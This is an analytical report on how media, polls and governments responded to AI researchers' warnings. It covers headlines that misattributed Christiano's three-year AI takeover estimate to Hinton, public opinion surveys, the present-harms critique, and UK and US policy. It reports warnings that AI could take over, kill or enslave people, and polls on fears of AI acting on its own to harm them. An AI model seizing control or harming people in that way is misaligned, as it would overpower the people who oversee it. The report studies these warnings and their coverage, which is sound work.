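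## How the press, the public and governments responded

Most people learn what these researchers think from headlines, which usually call Geoffrey Hinton "the godfather of AI". When Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award together in March 2019, The Verge used the nickname for all three. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) describes it as a nickname the British press likes to give Hinton.

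Readers quickly learn from the nickname that Hinton helped to create the technology and that his opinion on it deserves a hearing, but not how well he predicts what it will do next. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* includes his admission that he was off by about a factor of three when he expected AI to replace most radiologists within five years. That would move the date from 2021 to about 2031, so the corrected forecast is still untested.

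The "godfather of AI" label also hides disagreement among the people who share it. In 2026, LeCun appeared in one headline as an AI "godfather" with "zero concerns" about human extinction, while Hinton appeared in others as a godfather warning of it, so readers can't use the title to decide whom to believe. Some outlets qualify the label. Heren, in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*, writes "so-called" and mentions that some people in AI find Hinton too pessimistic, but also calls him a physicist. Hinton is a computer scientist who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

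Paul Christiano has no such nickname. Reporters mostly called him an OpenAI board member, although he was speaking for himself. That may help explain what happened to his best-known sentence.

### One warning in several versions

After Christiano's lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, Hinton said he would take the warning to government leaders in Dublin. The Telegraph published a story about Hinton's plan on 12 November, and outlets in several countries retold it.

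Four outlets credited The Telegraph: the Russian broadcaster TVC, the Romanian news sites Știrile ProTV and Digi24, and the Danish tabloid B.T., in Sanganee's *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (2026). Similar stories appeared in Iceland's DV, *Guðfaðir gervigreindar segir hana geta útrýmt mannkyninu á næstu þremur árum* (2026), and Pakistan's Daily The Patriot, *AI could cause the end of humanity in the next 3 years* (2026). La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) was more careful. The table gives the wording, translated where necessary.

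| Where | Wording | Who gives the three-year warning |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's lecture | "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" | Christiano |
| La Nouvelle Tribune | Hinton "relayed" a warning about "a possible takeover" | Christiano |
| Daily The Patriot | "could threaten all of humanity in the next three years" | Hinton |
| DV | AI "can wipe out humanity in the next three years" | Hinton |
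| Știrile ProTV | "could take over the world in the next three years" | Hinton in the opening, Christiano further down |
| TVC | "will take over the world within the next three years and kill humanity" | Hinton, who is "convinced" of it |
| Sanganee | "AI will kill us in three years" | Hinton, in the headline only |

Most of these versions attributed Christiano's figure to Hinton. The strongest also presented a risk as a certainty and a takeover as the death of humanity, although Christiano had allowed that people might survive a takeover but no longer govern themselves. TVC kept the condition "if it is not stopped", which the Danish headline dropped. The article under that headline never gives a figure of three years. It only quotes Hinton comparing his own ten years with Christiano's 18 months.

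In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20% over 30 years, as La Nouvelle Tribune reminded its readers. The Russian version instead has him certain that extinction will come within three years unless someone intervenes. At least some of the differences must have come from the outlets that retold the Telegraph's story, because they disagree about whether AI "could" or "will" take over.

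Hinton did lend his name to the warning, and he separately estimated on the American programme *Firing Line* that AI would become smarter than people in three to ten years, or between 2029 and 2036. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported this on 15 November under a headline that gave only the three-year figure. In April 2025 his range was 2029 to 2044, so he has since moved the latest date eight years closer and left the earliest unchanged. That change is more informative about his view of the pace of AI than anything in the takeover headlines, but his estimate doesn't cover what AI will do to people once it surpasses them.

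Headlines also reported Christiano's other remarks imprecisely. He had said that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. The headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, changed "most people in the room" to "you". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the lecture accurately and at length, but under the subtitle "AI will probably kill most of us".

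A most likely cause of death need not be a probable one, because it only has to beat each of the others. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If p is a person's chance of dying because of AI, and cancer accounts for a quarter of what remains, AI is the more likely cause when

p > (1 − p)/4

which means when p is above 20%. Taken literally, then, Christiano's remark implies a chance of at least about one in five for most of his audience. That is an extraordinary thing to say, but it is a long way from "probably".

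Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes Christiano as saying there is "maybe" a "20 percent" chance that within a year AI stops people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. The headline mentions death and enslavement but omits the collateral damage and the 20% figure. The article's opening also applies his coin-flip estimate to "the next year or so", although he gave no time frame for it and meant it only for development at full speed.

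*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) is a milder case. The title gives a plain figure, but Christiano had said only that the risk was more like 10% than 1%.

These articles can't show how common such mistakes were, and several outlets made none. Infobae named the right speaker and kept his caveats. It also reported that when Hinton introduced the second lecture, he said people could still avoid these dangers if they took the warning seriously. The misattribution could still do lasting damage to Hinton's reputation. If AI has not taken over by November 2029, critics will be able to cite newspaper articles saying he was convinced it would. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was already dismissing Hinton's whole record as a forecaster in September 2026.

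### What people told pollsters

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that another 27% thought the speed was about right.

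People who answer "too fast" are judging what would be good for the country. They can give that answer without having expected slower progress. They can even think progress is slow, if they also think the law is changing more slowly. The poll therefore measures concern and is weak evidence of whether the public shares Hinton's surprise.

About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as very or extremely important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was advancing too fast (76% to 54%), but similar shares of both parties prioritized human control.

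CBS News and YouGov had surveyed 2,051 adults the week before, from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents wanted AI development to slow down but also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, and it is hard to do both without an agreement between the two countries. Opinions in this poll did not closely follow party or age. The AP-NORC results differed more by party, perhaps because people tend to judge the government in office when they are asked about pace.

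The Pew Research Center asked AI experts and the public the same questions, and the two groups gave very different answers. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
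| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Very or extremely concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers within 20 years | 33% | 62% |
| More worried that the government will regulate too little than too much | about 60% | 56% |

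Experts were much less worried than the public about AI in general, which would have surprised anyone who knew the field only through Hinton and Bengio. The two groups agreed about false information and weak regulation, and experts were nearly twice as pessimistic as the public about truck drivers.

Pew drew its experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, some of them on business, policy or ethics, and the results represent only those who replied. Among these experts, 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Experts can also be excited about AI in daily life and still fear a remote disaster. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them also gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction.

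### Whether the warnings changed opinion

Pew has repeatedly asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned than excited about AI. The share who said they were was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by August 2023. It was 51% a year later and 50% in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults.

Concern jumped in the eight months that included the open letter calling for a pause and Hinton's departure from Google. In the same months tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, and employers, teachers and newspapers began to discuss what it would do to jobs and homework. The poll can't separate these causes. Concern didn't rise between August 2023 and June 2025, although Hinton won a Nobel Prize and used it to repeat his warning, and Bengio's international report came out. This is some evidence that the warnings weren't the main cause of the earlier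 jump, but the people such warnings can persuade may already have been persuaded in 2023.

Worries about work are better documented. In August 2025 Reuters and Ipsos found that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In the CBS News poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. This correlation may only reflect some people's tendency to be pessimistic on every question, but it is a more direct link between general pessimism and employment than any poll has found between general pessimism and Hinton.

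Personal experience also seems to affect opinion, though not always in the same direction. More workers told CBS News that AI would make their own jobs easier than said it would make them harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were more worried about the pace than those over 60. Young adults have also led the way in using AI, so familiarity evidently doesn't remove the worry. Their worry could come from using AI or from their job prospects, since they have the most to lose if employers stop hiring beginners.

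The Associated Press interviewed some poll respondents, and nobody in its story mentioned a scientist. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, imagined driverless trucks on the motorway day and night, then brought up *The Terminator*. A few interviews prove little, but Americans had seen murderous machines in Hollywood films decades before they heard Hinton's warnings.

### The objection about present harms

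Some researchers had objected from the start that these warnings were about the wrong thing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had studied bias in AI, lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said she was fired. When the pause letter of March 2023 cited that paper to support its warnings, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors published a reply. They wrote that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present" and result from how companies and people use automated systems. They named worker exploitation, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

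The harms they had in mind were well documented by then. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In 2020 the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because a face recognition system had wrongly matched him to a blurry picture of a thief.

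Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who had helped to organise protests at Google before leaving in 2019, directed the objection at Hinton himself. In May 2023 CNN asked Hinton about colleagues who had raised concerns at Google before him, and he said their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. Whittaker told Fast Company that it was disappointing to watch an "autumn-years redemption tour" by a man who hadn't supported Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, another researcher Google had pushed out, when they were risking their careers. She also said she was stunned that anyone could call the harms already falling on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers less than existential.

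In a reply to Rolling Stone that summer, Hinton wrote that digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, even though these were already happening and people needed to confront them urgently. He has also argued that bias is easier to correct in a machine than in a person, because engineers can freeze a program and measure how it treats different groups.

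Hinton was addressing which danger is greater, which is only part of what his critics had asked. A small chance of losing everything can outweigh a certain but limited harm, so his ranking is defensible if the chance is not negligible. But Whittaker's complaint about who had taken risks, and when, is about his conduct, and on that she has the stronger argument. Hinton was one of the most eminent people at Google in 2020 and could have defended Gebru with far less harm to himself than she suffered.

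Many of these critics also doubted that AI was progressing quickly. Lovely writes in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that people in AI ethics mostly think others overrate the pace of progress, and that they often dismiss artificial general intelligence as science fiction or even a fraud. Events since 2023 have made that view harder to defend. But the claim about distraction doesn't depend on it, because a fast-approaching danger can draw attention away from present harms as easily as an imaginary one.

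### Testing the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a flattering analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harms it already does, such as discrimination and misinformation, or described its benefits. The participants then rated how much various risks of AI worried them.

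Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not change their concern about bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In every group, present harms worried people much more than extinction did.

With so many participants, a large effect would probably have shown up. The AP-NORC poll fits the result, since about eight in ten Americans gave high priority both to human control of AI and to protecting workers. The experiments are also the best available evidence that warnings can change opinion. Random assignment rules out ChatGPT and the job market as explanations, because those affected every group alike. But the participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts outside a survey. The experiments also don't show how much a famous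 name adds to a warning's effect, because they compared kinds of stories rather than kinds of speakers.

Their main limit is that they measure worry, and a person can give both dangers the highest rating. Institutions have to choose. A newspaper has one front page, a parliamentary committee has a few hours for witnesses, and a foundation that funds research on controlling superintelligence can't spend the same money on the problem of wrongful arrests. Gebru and Whittaker were complaining largely about how institutions divide their attention. Hoes and Gilardi's result makes it much less plausible that Hinton has made the public indifferent to bias, but someone would have to count hearings, grants and column inches to find out whether institutions have shifted their attention.

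### What legislators and officials did

Britain may offer the clearest case of researchers influencing a government. In May 2023 Stuart Russell complained that ministers favoured a light touch despite warnings from their own civil servants, according to LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023). By June Matt Clifford, an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, was saying publicly that nobody yet knew how to control AI models. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reports that he thought AI might be able to help kill many people within two years. In November Sunak held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. A few weeks before the summit, Fortune (2023) wrote that governments had apparently heard the warnings from Hinton and others "loud and clear".

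The dates support this only in part. In late April, a week before Hinton's resignation became public, the government announced the taskforce that Clifford was advising on. Sunak also met the heads of the leading AI companies in May and wanted Britain to play a leading role in the technology. Hinton may have made the summit easier to justify, but the government had already begun the work behind it.

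The summit gave Bengio a lasting role. Participating governments backed a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and Britain asked him to chair it, which led to the International AI Safety Report. The report may matter more than any speech because it gives governments evidence from many researchers rather than one man's forecast.

Researchers' direct advice to governments has had less visible success. In 2024 Hinton told the BBC that people in Downing Street had consulted him about AI's effect on jobs, and that he had recommended a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. The government said it had no plans for one. In 2026 he was still advising British officials informally.

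Several AI researchers testified before the US Senate in 2023. In July, Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei appeared before a subcommittee. In September its leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models, but Congress did not enact the proposal. Also in September, LeCun, who like Bengio had won the Turing Award, defended the open publication of AI models before another Senate committee.

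In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Lovely credits people worried about catastrophic risk with helping to shape AI policy under Biden. Biden had also met Buolamwini and other experts that June, and the order addressed discrimination as well as safety. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is an AI had added to Biden's worries. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

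In 2024 Hinton and Bengio supported a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. LeCun opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people use them. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Hinton and Bengio can reasonably claim to have helped keep the subject under discussion between the two bills, but the legislators and an expert group appointed by Newsom wrote the terms.

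Officials in the second Trump administration rejected the warnings. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, the president's chief AI adviser, David Sacks, declared that the predictions of doom had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence a harmful distraction that events had effectively refuted, according to Lovely. Sacks and Krishnan were drawing a broad conclusion from one product launch. GPT-5 was close to METR's trend when it came out, and growth in time horizons has since sped up. In autumn 2026 Trump still opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage, and 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI.

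Fear of China suggests that researchers' predictions have also had a less welcome influence. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who said world-changing AI was imminent gave free publicity to the companies building it and persuaded the White House that the nation's survival depended on it. He cites Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who clashed with Amodei when Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, and then turned to OpenAI.

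Marcus writes only that the hype was perhaps part of Hegseth's reason, though a politician can hear "this technology could overpower governments" and decide to own it first. Armed forces were buying AI long before 2023, and the companies advertised their products' power without help from their critics. Nobody can observe what governments would have done if Hinton had stayed at Google and kept quiet, so it is equally hard to blame the warnings for the race or credit them with the summit.

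Hinton doesn't seem to expect much from testimony alone. He told The Guardian that the "AI Chernobyl" he predicts might finally bring people to their senses. Asked which people he meant, he said the world's leaders, "except Trump", 444 reported.
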